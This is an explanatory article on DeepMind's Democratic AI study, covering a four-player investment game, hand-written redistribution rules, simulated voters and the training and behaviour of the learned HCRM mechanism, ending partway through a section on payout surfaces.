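# DeepMind's Democratic AI redistribution mechanism and the attempt to state it as a simpler rule

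## The investment game and three ways to share its proceeds

Democratic AI is a method for designing economic rules with machine learning, in which a rule counts as good if people vote for it. Koster, Balaguer and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and the University of Exeter described it in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, published in July 2022. They trained a neural network to divide the earnings of a four-player investment game, using reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program step by step to earn a higher score, in this case more votes. They named the rule it learned the Human Centred Redistribution Mechanism, or HCRM. In their description, it pays people roughly according to the fraction of their own funds they put in, and gives almost nothing to those who put in little. It won more votes than each of three rules that the researchers had written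 by hand.

The work belongs to mechanism design, the branch of economics that starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that will produce it when people follow their own interests. Common examples include auctions, tax schedules and voting systems. Economists normally write down a rule and then work out how people will behave under it, but here an optimiser found the rule, which is encoded in the weights of a neural network.

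A readable version of the rule is worth having because nobody wrote the original, so nobody can tell immediately what it will pay in a given case, or why. *Deep mechanism design* (Tacchetti, Koster and colleagues, 2025), a review by largely the same group, argues that social policies gain legitimacy by being transparent, and that the outputs of deep networks are often hard to interpret. People can dispute a tax schedule because they can read it. For the sake of transparency, the 2022 team gave the network no memory of earlier rounds, so its payouts depend only on what players have and what they give in the current round.

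A short description helps only if it matches the rule people would live under. One direct way to test this would be to write the description as an explicit formula, let people play under it, and compare the results with those under HCRM. Neither the 2022 article nor its preprint reports such a trial. The same group built and tested a simplified rule in a study published in 2025, but it was for a different game and derived from a different learned policy, so its success or failure is not evidence about HCRM.

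### The game

Four people play the game as a group. At the start of each round, every player receives an endowment *e* of whole coins. One player, the head player, always receives 10 coins. The other three, the tail players, receive equal endowments of 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 coins each, depending on the endowment condition. In the condition (10, 4, 4, 4), for instance, the head player receives 10 coins and each tail player receives 4. The head player is chosen at random, and endowments stay fixed for the whole session.

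Each player then privately splits the endowment, putting some coins, *c*, into a shared fund and keeping the rest, *e* − *c*, which earns nothing. The fund is multiplied by 1.6 (written *r*). A redistribution mechanism, meaning a rule that turns the four endowments and contributions into payouts, then divides the whole fund among the players. A player's return for the round is *y* + *e* − *c*, where *y* is the payout and *e* − *c* is the coins kept.

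A full session had 34 rounds. The first ten were a tutorial in which the players shared the fund equally. In each of the next two blocks of ten rounds, a different mechanism, which the players called a "referee", divided the fund. The players then voted on which referee to bring back for the last four rounds. The team sought crowdworkers in Britain and the United States as players. They played live against one another for 20 to 30 minutes and earned up to £8, part of which depended on the coins they won. The exchange rate from coins to money varied inversely with the group's total endowment, which kept the stakes about even between rich and poor groups.

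The players knew how the game worked but had to learn each referee's rule from experience. After every round, a screen showed each player what all four had contributed, what an equal split would have paid, and what the referee paid instead. These screens appear in the preprint, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), *Human-centered mechanism design with Democratic AI*. Because the screens presented every rule as a departure from equal shares, they might have biased the results, so the team ran a control in which players also went through a block of proportional payouts after the tutorial. Koster and colleagues describe performance in the conditions they checked as almost identical, but they do not publish the control data.

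Equal sharing has the well-known flaw of rewarding players who hold back coins. If the four contributions add up to *C*, the fund is worth 1.6*C* and each player receives a quarter of it, 0.4*C*. Each coin contributed therefore returns 0.4 coins to every player, including the giver. The giver loses 0.6 coins and the group as a whole gains 0.6, whatever the others do. Economists call the 0.4 the marginal per capita return. When it is below 1, each player earns more by keeping their coins and taking a share of what the others' contributions produce, which is called free riding. If everyone does this when *r* is above 1, the group earns less than it would if everyone contributed.

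One of the tutorial screens shows the problem. The player viewing it puts in 6 coins, another player puts in 4, and the other two put in nothing. The fund grows from 10 to 16 coins, and everybody receives 4. The most generous player loses 2 coins, the other contributor breaks even, and each free rider gains 4.

### Three rules and one example

Koster and colleagues chose three hand-written rules as rivals for their network, and took each from a position in the philosophy of distributive justice.

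The **strict egalitarian** rule pays everyone the same amount, *y* = *rC*/4, as in the tutorial. The team cites the philosopher Kai Nielsen's defence of radical egalitarianism for it.

The **libertarian** rule, for which they cite Robert Nozick, pays each player in proportion to the coins contributed, so *y* = *rc*. A player who puts in 5 coins gets 8 back, whatever the others do. Tacchetti and colleagues describe this as turning the game into several one-player games side by side.

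The **liberal egalitarian** rule, for which they cite Ronald Dworkin, pays by relative contribution, *c*/*e*, the share of a player's means that goes into the fund. The idea is that people answer for their choices but not for their starting position. If *P* is the sum of the four relative contributions, then

*y* = *rC* × (*c*/*e*) / *P*.

In their announcement on DeepMind's website, Koster and colleagues ask whether two people who contribute the same amount should get the same share if one gave everything they had and the other gave only a fraction. The libertarian rule gives them equal shares, while the liberal egalitarian rule gives more to the person who contributed everything.

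If the head player in the condition (10, 4, 4, 4) gives 5 coins and each tail player gives all 4, contributions come to 17 and the fund is worth 27.2. Giving half is quite ordinary for a head player, since most opened with 0, 5 or 10 coins. Under equal shares, everyone receives 6.8. Under the libertarian rule, the head player receives 8 and each tail player 6.4. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the relative contributions are 0.5 for the head player and 1 for each tail player, which sum to 3.5. The head player therefore gets 0.5/3.5 of the fund, about 3.9 coins, and each tail player gets 1/3.5, about 7.8.

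| Rule | Head payout | Payout per tail player | Head return | Return per tail player |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 | 11.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 | 13.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 | 8.9 | 7.8 |

The group earns 32.2 coins in every row because the rules only redistribute money already in the fund. The head player starts the round with 10 coins, gives half to the fund and, under the liberal egalitarian rule, ends with 8.9. Contributing therefore loses the player 1.1 coins, even though the fund grew by 60 per cent.

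### A family of rules with two dials

The three rules are points in a larger space, which Koster and colleagues call the ideological manifold and which they used to look for strong opponents for their network. Two numbers fix each rule in it. The first, *w*, sets how far a player's payout depends on the player's own giving as against the giving of the others. The second, *v*, sets how far relative contributions count as against absolute ones. Each payout mixes an absolute part and a relative part:

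*y*(abs) = *r* × [*w* × own *c* + (1 − *w*) × average *c* of the other three]

*y*(rel) = *r* × (*C*/*P*) × [*w* × own *c*/*e* + (1 − *w*) × average *c*/*e* of the other three]

*y* = *v* × *y*(rel) + (1 − *v*) × *y*(abs)

The factor *C*/*P* converts relative contributions back into coins, so that the payouts always add up to the whole fund.

When *w* = 1, only a player's own giving matters. Setting *v* = 0 then gives the libertarian rule, *y* = *rc*, and setting *v* = 1 gives the liberal egalitarian rule. At *v* = 0.5, the head player in the example would receive about 5.9 coins and each tail player about 7.1.

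Setting *w* = 1/4 gives equal sharing. The absolute part then contains a quarter of the player's own contribution plus three quarters of the other three players' average. Three quarters of their average is a quarter of their total, so the bracket equals *C*/4 for everyone and the payout is *rC*/4. In the relative part, the same arithmetic gives *P*/4 in the bracket, the *P* cancels, and the payout is again *rC*/4. Because both parts give the same payout, *v* makes no difference.

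The parameter *w* also determines whether free riding is profitable. When *v* = 0, a player gets back 1.6*w* coins for each coin they contribute to the fund. That return is 0.4 coins at *w* = 1/4 and 1.6 at *w* = 1. It equals 1 at *w* = 0.625, so a selfish player keeps everything when *w* is below that value and contributes everything when it is above.

The family is fairly small, though. All of its formulas are smooth mixtures of contributions, with no cut-off. HCRM reportedly withholds payment from people who give less than about half of their means, and no setting of *v* and *w* can do this.

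### With equal endowments, two of the rules are one rule

In the condition (10, 10, 10, 10) the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules pay exactly the same amounts. The proof takes two lines. If everyone has the same endowment *e*, the relative contributions sum to *P* = *C*/*e*. A player's share of the fund under the liberal egalitarian rule is then

(*c*/*e*) / (*C*/*e*) = *c*/*C*,

and the payout is *rC* × *c*/*C* = *rc*, which is the libertarian rule. (If nobody gives anything, the fund is empty and both rules pay nothing.)

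The argument applies to the whole family of rules. When endowments are equal, *C*/*P* equals *e*, which cancels the *e* in every relative contribution and makes the relative part identical to the absolute part. The parameter *v* then has no effect, and only *w* matters. This fits the philosophy, since a rule that corrects for unequal starting positions has nothing to correct when the positions are equal. The two rules are identical at equal endowments, so any gap between them in the data there must come from chance, the order of play or who happened to be in the groups.

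### What a selfish player would do

When endowments differ, the liberal egalitarian rule creates its own incentive problem for the player with the largest endowment.

Stay with (10, 4, 4, 4) and suppose that the tail players give everything. Let the head player give *c* coins. The fund is worth 1.6 × (*c* + 12). The head player's relative contribution is *c*/10 against three tail players at 1 each, so the head player's share is *c*/(*c* + 30). The return is

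10 − *c* + 1.6*c*(*c* + 12)/(*c* + 30),

which simplifies to

10 + 0.6*c*(*c* − 18)/(*c* + 30).

The second term is zero when *c* = 0 and negative for every *c* between 0 and 18. The head player has only 10 coins, so they lose by giving any amount. They end with 10 coins if they give nothing, about 8.9 if they give 5, and 8.8 if they give all 10. A coin from the head player adds as much to the fund as a coin from anyone else, but it earns a smaller claim on the fund because it is a tenth of the head player's coins, while a tail player's coin is a quarter of theirs.

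The head player's coins count for less in the division, so each coin a tail player contributes raises their own payout by at least 1.6 coins, whatever the others give. Selfish tail players who understood the rule would contribute everything, while a selfish head player would contribute nothing.

*HCMD-zero* (Balaguer, Köster and colleagues, 2022), a companion paper from the same group, analyses the other two rules in the same game. Under equal sharing, the only Nash equilibrium, a set of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own, is for everyone to contribute nothing. Under proportional payouts, rational players contribute everything. For one round of (10, 4, 4, 4), the three cases compare as follows.

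| Rule | What selfish players give | Head return | Return per tail player | Group total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Nobody gives | 10 | 4 | 22 |
| Libertarian | Everybody gives everything | 16 | 6.4 | 35.2 |
| Liberal egalitarian | Tail players give everything, head player nothing | 10 | 6.4 | 29.2 |

A tail player ends up with 6.4 coins under either of the last two rules. The liberal egalitarian rule is supposed to help those who start with less, but if the head player is entirely selfish, it doesn't help them and only leaves the head player with 6 fewer coins than the other rule does. If the head player gave everything under this rule, all four players would end up with 8.8 coins. Each tail player would gain 2.4 coins, but the head player would have less than the 10 coins they started with.

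The liberal egalitarian rule gives the head player a stronger incentive to contribute when endowments are more equal. When everyone gives everything, the rule pays equal shares, so the head player receives 0.4 × (10 + 3 × tail endowment), which exceeds 10 only if the tail endowment is above 5. A selfish head player therefore keeps everything when the tail players start with 2 or 4 coins. When they start with 6, 8 or 10 coins and give them all, the head player does best by giving all 10.

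A rule that shifts money towards the tail players may win votes, because they are three of the four voters, but it can also leave them poorer. In (10, 2, 2, 2), the head player holds 10 of the group's 16 coins. Balaguer and colleagues point out that too much redistribution will discourage that player from contributing, which leaves less to redistribute.

This reasoning assumes that players know the rule and care only about their own coins. In the experiments, players had to discover the rule over ten rounds, and Balaguer and colleagues leave open whether these players were trying to maximise their earnings at all, or were also acting on some notion of fairness.

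### Experiment 1: how people gave under each rule

Koster and colleagues report contributions from 756 players, in groups of four, under the three hand-written rules. The three endowment conditions were (10, 2, 2, 2), (10, 4, 4, 4) and (10, 10, 10, 10).

Under equal sharing, giving fell over the ten rounds, as it usually does in games of this type. The decline among head players was statistically significant in all three conditions, most clearly with equal endowments (*P* < 0.001) and least clearly with tail endowments of 2 (*P* = 0.023).

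Under the libertarian rule, head players gave more as the rounds went on, again in all three conditions (*P* < 0.001 in each). They had not been told that each coin they put in the fund would return 1.6 coins, but they evidently worked it out.

Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players quickly learned to contribute, with reliable increases at endowments of both 2 and 4 coins (*P* < 0.001). Head players showed no reliable change over time in those conditions (*P* = 0.139 and 0.601), which left the fund smaller. The selfish calculation correctly predicts the direction of change for tail players. It also predicts that head players will cut their contributions to nothing once they understand the rule, but their contributions stayed flat across the ten rounds. Head players may have been slow to learn, or reluctant to give nothing while poorer players gave all they had. The contribution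 data alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Time had a modest effect on head players' contributions under equal sharing and the libertarian rule, with round number accounting for about 1 to 7 per cent of the variance. Contributions also differed a great deal from person to person.

The team also tested whether head players gave less when the others were poorer. They did under the liberal egalitarian rule (*P* < 0.001) but not under equal sharing (*P* = 0.745). Both results match the incentives. Under equal sharing, contributing a coin costs the giver 0.6 coins however much the other players have. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player's best choice switches from contributing everything to contributing nothing when the tail endowment drops below 5.

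The evidence is less clear for the libertarian rule. In the preprint, Koster and colleagues reported that head players gave reliably less under inequality with this rule too (*P* < 0.001). In the journal version, they report *P* = 0.069 for the same comparison and call it not significant, although a figure caption still describes head players' giving as rising with equality. The journal's statistic takes precedence. A selfish player would have no reason to respond to inequality, since the libertarian payout doesn't depend on anyone else's endowment, so a real effect would have to come from something like discomfort at the inequality. The team's general conclusion that inequality dampened productivity therefore rests mainly on the liberal egalitarian rule.

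The data for Experiment 1 come from a study that tested an early version of HCRM against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, not from one designed as a clean comparison of the three rules. The authors set aside the early HCRM's results and the votes. The figures for equal sharing come from the tutorial block, which everyone played first, as beginners and with no referee on the screen. The team also did not counterbalance the order of the later blocks by having half of the groups play under the rules in the opposite order. Differences between rules could therefore partly reflect practice or what players had just experienced.

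The degrees of freedom in the published tests imply that all 189 groups (756 players) played under equal sharing, but that only 92 went on to play under the libertarian rule and the other 97 under the liberal egalitarian one. That leaves around 30 groups for each endowment under each of those two rules, and any comparison between the two rules is between different people.

Still, practice on its own is a poor explanation for the pattern. It would have to lower giving in the first block and raise it in a later one, and under the liberal egalitarian rule it would have to affect tail players but not head players. Koster and colleagues also report a nearly identical pattern in their second experiment, where they counterbalanced the order. In that experiment, equal sharing also had a referee, who looked at the equal split each round and left it unchanged.

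## How the rule was learned from simulated voters

People change what they contribute when the rule changes, so old games alone aren't enough to predict how a new rule would perform. Koster and colleagues judged that testing every draft of their rule on real players would be far too slow and expensive. During training, the network divided the fund in about 5 million ten-round games, which would have taken human players 20 million sittings.

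The team first collected games between real people, trained neural networks to imitate those players, and gave the imitations a formula for voting. A second network, the mechanism designer, then learned a redistribution rule that would win the imitations' votes. The team tried this rule on new people, added those games to the data, and repeated the process. The final rule was HCRM.

### Virtual players

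The simulated voters were trained on about 4,000 datasets from pilot experiments, some of them incomplete. According to the breakdown in Koster and colleagues' preprint, these contained 4,809 blocks of ten rounds, played under various mechanisms that included early versions of HCRM. Most blocks did not use the endowments of the later experiments. Only 322 used (10, 2, 2, 2) and 326 used (10, 4, 4, 4), while 966 had equal endowments. The largest group, 1,271 blocks, used (10, 5, 4, 3), and many others had random endowments. No blocks used (10, 6, 6, 6) or (10, 8, 8, 8), so the simulated voters had to generalise from other cases in two of the five later conditions.

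Many of the pilot games were also missing players. The methods text mentions "a handful" of games in which somebody dropped out, but the breakdown shows full groups of four in only 2,491 blocks. In the other 2,318, a bot that contributed at random replaced at least one player. The team excluded the bots' choices from the training data but kept those of the people in the same blocks, who were reacting to a group that behaved partly at random.

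Each virtual player is a recurrent neural network, a type that carries information forward from one step to the next. After each round it receives the endowment, contribution, relative contribution and payout of all four players, 16 numbers in total. It then gives a probability for each contribution it could make in the next round, from 0 to 10 coins, excluding any above its endowment. The simulation draws the actual contribution from those probabilities. Like the human players, the network is never shown the rule, and its only information about the rule comes from the payouts so far.

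The team trained these networks on real games, penalising them when they gave a low probability to what the person did next. Training took 30,000 updates and less than six hours on ordinary processors.

The team checked the imitations against games played by another 384 people under the conditions planned for the main experiments. They also used those games to choose the size and settings of the network, so the check is not fully independent. The preprint plots the round-by-round contributions of virtual and human players side by side for each rule and endowment condition and notes their similarity, but this is a comparison by eye. The imitations only had to be good enough to train a rule that real people would like, and the later votes test that more directly than the plots do.

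### How a virtual player votes

After playing one block under mechanism A and one under mechanism B, a virtual player votes for A with probability

*p*(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1.4 × (*R*(A) − *R*(B)))).

*R* is the player's relative payout, *y*/*e*, summed over the ten rounds of a block. The formula is a logistic function, an S-shaped curve that gives 50 per cent when the two sums are equal and approaches 0 or 100 per cent as the difference between them grows. The number 1.4 is its slope. Koster and colleagues report that a wide range of slopes led to similar rules.

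One extra coin adds 0.1 to the relative payout of a player who started the round with 10 coins, and 0.5 to that of a player who started with 2. If the two mechanisms are otherwise level, the formula gives these chances of a vote for the one that pays more:

| Endowment | Added relative payout per coin | One extra coin in the whole block | One extra coin in every round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 66.8% | 99.9% |
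| 4 | 0.25 | 58.7% | 97.1% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 53.5% | 80.2% |

Dividing payouts by the endowment never changes which mechanism a virtual player prefers. The player has the same endowment in both blocks, so the mechanism that pays more coins also has the higher relative payout. The division does change how strongly each coin sways the vote, and a coin sways a player endowed with 2 coins five times as strongly as one endowed with 10.

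This gives the designer another reason to favour the tail players, besides their being three of the four voters. Suppose the two mechanisms are level in (10, 2, 2, 2), and one of them moves a single coin from the head player to one tail player. The head player's chance of voting for that mechanism falls by 3.5 percentage points, and the tail player's rises by 16.8. This effect weakens as the gap grows. Once a tail player is 99 per cent likely to vote for a mechanism, further coins can barely raise that chance and are better spent elsewhere.

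The formula also counts payouts rather than returns, so the coins a player keeps don't affect the vote. This matters most for the head player. If everyone in (10, 4, 4, 4) gives everything under the liberal egalitarian rule, the head player gets back 8.8 coins a round. A head player who gives nothing under another rule gets no payout but ends each round with 10 coins. A virtual head player who experienced both would almost certainly vote for the first rule, even though it left them 1.2 coins a round poorer. The designer therefore gains votes by drawing coins into the fund, even from players who would have done better to keep them.

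The formula doesn't include fairness or what the other players received. The preprint gives some support for such a narrow model. In the questionnaire after the vote, players' answers about which referee would be better for them individually predicted their votes far better than any other answer (*t* of about 26). All the other answers except the one about leniency also predicted votes, and Koster and colleagues conclude that voting was mostly but not exclusively self-interested.

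### Checking the formula against real votes

The team chose relative payout because it had been the best predictor of votes in the pilot games. After the main experiments, they revisited the question with a logistic regression, which estimated how much each of three quantities shifted the odds of a vote. The quantities were the voter's relative payout, the voter's absolute payout in coins, and the whole group's contributions, each measured as the total under HCRM minus the total under the rival. The preprint gives the following *t* statistics. A *t* statistic is an estimate divided by its standard error, and values beyond about 2 in either direction are conventionally significant. The last row is for a rule trained on simulated players who maximise their own return.

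| Rival to HCRM | Relative payout | Absolute payout | Total contributions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.70 | 1.93 | −0.30 |
| Libertarian | 2.45 | 3.72 | −1.70 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 4.15 | 5.31 | −1.50 |
| Rational mechanism | 3.41 | 1.29 | 0.16 |

The table supports the preprint's claim that relative payout is the only one of the three predictors to reach significance in all four comparisons. Total contributions don't reach it in any. The table doesn't support the claim in the adjacent text that relative payout is the strongest predictor in all four, because absolute payout has a larger *t* statistic against both the libertarian and the liberal egalitarian rule.

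The two payout measures are hard to separate. Among players with the same endowment, one is a fixed multiple of the other, so the regression can tell them apart only by comparing players with different endowments. In effect, it estimates how much more an extra coin affects a poor player's vote than a rich player's. If only relative payout mattered, as the virtual players' formula assumes, a coin would count five times as much for a player endowed with 2 coins as for one endowed with 10, and if only absolute payout mattered, it would count the same for both. Where both measures have a positive effect, as they do against the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules, the ratio is between one and five.

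So the formula probably gets the direction right but overstates the size, at least in those two comparisons. Training would then have given the tail players somewhat more influence than real tail players have. Against the same two rivals, HCRM also won votes that none of the regression's three quantities explains, which the preprint attributes to missing variables. The team tried versions that added the Gini coefficient (a measure of inequality) and other players' payouts, but they fitted less well.

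### Choosing an opponent

The designer needed a rival rule to train against because each vote was between two rules. To find the hardest opponent, Koster and colleagues held a simulated tournament within the two-parameter family of hand-written rules. They set *w* (the weight on a player's own giving) and *v* (the weight on relative contributions) each to 0, ½ or 1, which gives nine rules, and had virtual players vote on every pair.

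The liberal egalitarian rule (*v* = 1, *w* = 1) beat all eight of the others:

| Opponent | Liberal egalitarian share of votes |
|---|---|
| *w* = 1, *v* = ½ (halfway to libertarian) | 0.506 |
| *w* = 1, *v* = 0 (libertarian) | 0.533 |
| *w* = ½, any *v* | 0.575 to 0.579 |
| *w* = 0, any *v* | 0.653 to 0.657 |

Its big wins came against rules that barely reward a player's own giving. At *v* = 0, a player gets back 0.8 coins for each coin contributed when *w* is ½, and none when *w* is 0, so the fund shrinks and everyone's payouts fall. Among the three rules that reward a player's own giving, the choice between relative and absolute contributions changed only about 3 per cent of the votes.

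The lead of 0.006 over the nearest rival may be noise. The preprint's estimates are based on 4,096 simulated blocks. If each pairing was tested on that many blocks and each block gave four independent votes, the standard error would be about 0.004, and the lead would be one and a half standard errors. This matters little, since the rule halfway to libertarian would have been nearly as hard to beat.

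The journal article describes the winner as the strongest competitor "among the entire space of mechanisms" and as the tournament's only Nash equilibrium, meaning that two designers who each wanted the most votes would both pick it. The published results cover nine points in that space. They do not include strict equality, at *w* = ¼, though it probably would not have won, given how the rules on either side of it did.

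The tournament was a sensible way to pick an opponent for the mechanism, but it is weak evidence that people prefer liberal egalitarian rules. The winning rule pays by *c*/*e*, and the simulated voters' formula counts *y*/*e*. That formula gives extra weight to the tail players, who gain from the rule. A different voting formula could have changed the order of the top three.

### The network that sets the payouts

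The mechanism designer receives 12 numbers each round: four endowments, four contributions and four relative contributions. It produces one raw score, *z*, for each player. A function called softmax then turns the scores into shares of the fund:

share of player *i* = exp(*zᵢ*) / (exp(*z*₁) + exp(*z*₂) + exp(*z*₃) + exp(*z*₄)).

Raw scores of 2, 1, 1 and 1, for example, become shares of 47.5 per cent for the first player and 17.5 per cent for each of the others. The shares always sum to one, so the network has to pay out the whole fund. Every share is also above zero, so each player receives something whenever there is money in the fund, though the amount can be arbitrarily small.

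Because the designer has no memory of earlier rounds, it can't punish a player for last round's free riding or reward a long record of giving. Koster and colleagues point out that this makes the rule easier to read and also protects privacy, because the rule can't track anybody's history. Balaguer and colleagues, who also used a memoryless network in the same game, say they could not have analysed its policy as they did if it had had memory.

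The network also treats all player positions alike. It is a graph network, which represents each player as a node linked to the others. One function computes a message along every link from the numbers of the two players it connects, and another combines each player's numbers with the sum of the incoming messages. Because the same two functions serve all four players, swapping two players' endowments and contributions would swap their payouts, and two players with the same endowment and contribution always receive the same amount. The network can still favour poorer players over richer ones, because endowments are among its inputs.

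The designer consists of two such networks in sequence, with layers 32 units wide. Based on the layer sizes in the article, and assuming the usual constant terms, it has roughly 7,700 adjustable numbers, compared with two for the hand-written family. The restrictions limit what the network can do, but nobody could work out a payout by reading its weights.

### Training for votes

Each training step simulated 1,024 games, half under the designer's current rule and half under the liberal egalitarian rule. The team paired the games, and the four virtual players in each pair voted, which made 2,048 votes per step. The tail players had 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 10 coins, a wider range than in the experiments with people, to make the network less likely to overfit to a few cases. After 10,000 steps, the team froze the weights.

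The objective, *J*, is the expected number of votes, out of four, for the designer's rule. It equals the sum of the virtual players' chances of voting for that rule. Because *J* counts votes and not elections won, a rule that gets three votes in every group scores 3, and so does one that gets all four votes in half of the groups and two in the other half.

To improve the rule, the training program needs the gradient of *J*, which shows how the score would change if each weight moved slightly. The weights influence the votes in two ways. First, they set the shares, which determine the payouts that the voters compare. Each step here is a smooth formula, so ordinary calculus works. Second, payouts in one round influence what the virtual players contribute in the next, and so the size of the fund. Each contribution is a whole number of coins drawn at random, such as 3 or 4, so the program can't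 differentiate it the same way.

Schulman, Heess and colleagues (2015), in *Gradient Estimation Using Stochastic Computation Graphs*, gave a general method for such mixed cases. The draw itself has no slope, but the probability of drawing each number does. For a score *f* that depends on weights *θ* both directly and through random draws with probability *p*, the gradient of the average score is the average of

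∂*f*/∂*θ* + *f* × ∂log *p*/∂*θ*.

The first term covers the smooth part. The second makes a draw more likely when a high score followed it. Koster and colleagues implement this with a stand-in formula, which standard software can differentiate to obtain the right gradient:

*S* = *J* + ⊥(*J*) × Σᵢ Σₜ₌₂¹⁰ log *p*(⊥(*cᵢᵗ*)).

Here *cᵢᵗ* is the contribution of player *i* in round *t*, and *p* is the probability the virtual player assigned to it. The symbol ⊥ means that the software treats what is inside the brackets as a fixed number. The sum starts at round 2 because players make their first contributions before they have seen any payout. The virtual players' networks stay frozen, so their probabilities change only because the designer's payouts, which they receive as inputs, change.

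The second term lets the designer learn about incentives. Training can then account for the fact that a head player who gets too little back gives less in later rounds, and that the mechanism wins fewer votes as a result. Without this term, training would treat contributions as given and divide the existing fund to please the most voters, which would mean taking from the head player.

The second term is also noisy, so the team subtracts the batch's average score from *J* to reduce the noise. As an invented example, suppose a head player gives either everything or nothing, with equal probability, and the rule wins 2.5 votes in the first case and 2 in the second. Raising the probability of giving by a small amount raises the expected votes by half that amount, so the correct gradient is 0.5. The raw estimate is 2.5 × 2 = 5 when the player gives and 2 × (−2) = −4 when they don't. These average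 to 0.5, but each is far from it. If the program first subtracts the mean score of 2.25, the estimates become 0.25 × 2 and −0.25 × (−2), which both equal 0.5. Some noise remains in real training, but Schulman and colleagues show that the subtraction leaves the average unchanged and generally cuts the variance substantially.

After training, HCRM narrowly beat the liberal egalitarian rule, the opponent it had trained against, in simulation. It won 51.0 to 51.9 per cent of the virtual players' votes, depending on the endowment condition. It won 52.1 to 60.6 per cent against the libertarian rule and 60.5 to 67.5 per cent against equal shares. The libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules pay the same amounts when endowments are equal, so HCRM should score the same against both. Its scores were nearly the same, at 52.1 and 51.9 per cent respectively.

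### New people, and round again

Simulated votes can't show whether the simulation is right, so the team ended each pass by recruiting new people. The virtual players helped with this step too. In a reporting form attached to the copy of the journal article that *The Geneva Observer* hosts as *Designing Human Centered AI Mechanisms* (2022), the team states that it set its sample sizes by simulation with neural networks. According to the form, data collection ran from November 2019 to August 2021.

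Repeating the loop matters because a better rule puts the virtual players in situations that no human player in the data faced. Koster and colleagues acknowledge that the designer's payouts could lie outside the human data, in which case the virtual players had to generalise. During training the virtual players also respond to their own simulated history, so an error in round 2 can carry over into round 3.

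Balaguer and colleagues measured this problem in HCMD-zero, their own version of the method, which went through seven passes. On games from the fourth pass, a player model trained only on the first two passes had a normalised error of 23.3 per cent, against 13.8 per cent for a model also trained on the third. People behaved differently as the rule changed, so models trained on older games became less accurate. The team therefore stopped each intermediate pass after 2,000 training steps, before the rule could drift too far from the data, and allowed 10,000 only in the last. They also point out that real people have to live under the unfinished rules, which is harmless in a game for small sums but might not be elsewhere.

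HCMD-zero also helps with the doubts about the voting formula and the opponent, because it used neither. Its designer trained against copies of itself. Its voting model was a simple weighted sum of every player's endowments, contributions and payouts over the ten rounds, with weights learned from real votes. The team collected those votes by having each group play two blocks under the same mechanism and choose the one they preferred, so the blocks differed only in how people happened to play. The method used 1,242 games, about a quarter of the data behind HCRM, and produced a rule that Balaguer and colleagues describe as similar to HCRM.

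That is fairly good evidence that the assumed voting formula and the liberal egalitarian opponent did not by themselves produce the shape of the rule. It isn't conclusive, since the team judged the similarity from plots of the two rules, and both projects imitated human contributions with the same kind of network. Outsiders would find it hard to test this further by retraining HCRM under other assumptions, because the public repository from Koster and colleagues describes a notebook that loads the experimental data but mentions no training code.

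## What the learned rule pays, and to whom

HCRM exists only as a network's frozen weights, so any description of it has to be based on its payouts. In the journal article, Koster and colleagues report that HCRM pays players roughly in proportion to relative contribution, *c*/*e*, as the liberal egalitarian rule does, but returns "almost nothing" to those who give less than about half of their endowment.

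Koster and colleagues call paying by relative contribution progressive, because it helps those who start with less at the expense of those who start with more. Withholding payment from low givers penalizes free riding by rich and poor alike. They conclude that HCRM combines ideas from across the political spectrum rather than fitting a single philosophy of distributive justice.

In their announcement on DeepMind's website, Koster and colleagues instead emphasize reward, writing that the system "especially rewarded" players whose relative contribution was more generous. The two accounts are compatible because HCRM always pays out the whole fund, so every coin it withholds from a low giver goes to another player.

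When endowments are equal, the libertarian and liberal egalitarian rules coincide, and both return 1.6 coins for each coin contributed. Tacchetti and colleagues write in their 2025 review that HCRM, the learned policy, "overcompensated" giving in this case. They presume that the extra reward was there to help players, who had to discover the rule by playing, learn sooner that contributing pays.

HCRM can't overcompensate everybody, since the fund holds only 1.6 coins per coin contributed. It can overcompensate only players who give more than the others, and the extra coins come out of the others' shares. To illustrate, suppose an invented rule makes each player's share of the fund proportional to the square of their relative contribution, (*c*/*e*)². This rule tends to favor similar players to HCRM, though it isn't fitted to it. Suppose four players have 10 coins each, and one gives all 10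 while the others give 5 each. The fund is then worth 40 coins. The libertarian rule pays 16 coins to the most generous player and 8 to each of the others. The squared rule pays about 22.9 and 5.7, so the most generous player gets back 2.3 coins for each coin contributed and the others get 1.1.

Players do lose more by holding back under such a rule. If everybody is giving 10 coins, a player who keeps one of them loses 0.6 coins under the libertarian rule and 1.7 under the squared rule, which should be easier to notice. But a libertarian payout doesn't depend on anyone else's choices, so players learn from a weaker but less noisy signal. The review's explanation is plausible, but establishing it would require comparing learning speeds.

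### How to make a payout surface

The main picture of HCRM is the payout surface, which the authors call a beach plot. This coloured square shows what share of the fund goes to the head player. The vertical axis is the head player's relative contribution, and the horizontal axis is the tail players' average relative contribution. Warm colours mean a larger share for the head player, and cold colours mean a larger share for the tail players.

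Koster and colleagues explain in the preprint that they made these plots by taking one endowment condition at a time and going through every possible combination of contributions. In (10, 4, 4, 4), the head player can give any of 11 amounts (0 to 10 coins) and each tail player any of 5, which makes 11 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 1,375 combinations. They recorded the head player's share for each combination in a four-dimensional table, with one dimension per player.

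A four-dimensional table is hard to visualize, so the team averaged over the three tail players. All combinations with the same head contribution and the same average tail contribution go into one cell. The tail players can give 0 to 12 coins in total, so the table shrinks to 11 rows and 13 columns, or 143 cells.

On the diagonal from bottom left to top right, all players on average give the same fraction of what they have. In the top left corner, the head player gives everything and the tail players give nothing, and in the bottom right corner the reverse is true. At the bottom left nobody gives anything, so there is no fund to share.

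### What the surfaces look like

The surfaces of the hand-written rules follow from their formulas. Let *h* be the head player's relative contribution, *t* the average relative contribution of the tail players, and *e* the tail endowment. The head player's share of the fund is then

- strict egalitarian: 1/4
- libertarian: 10*h* / (10*h* + 3*et*)
- liberal egalitarian: *h* / (*h* + 3*t*)

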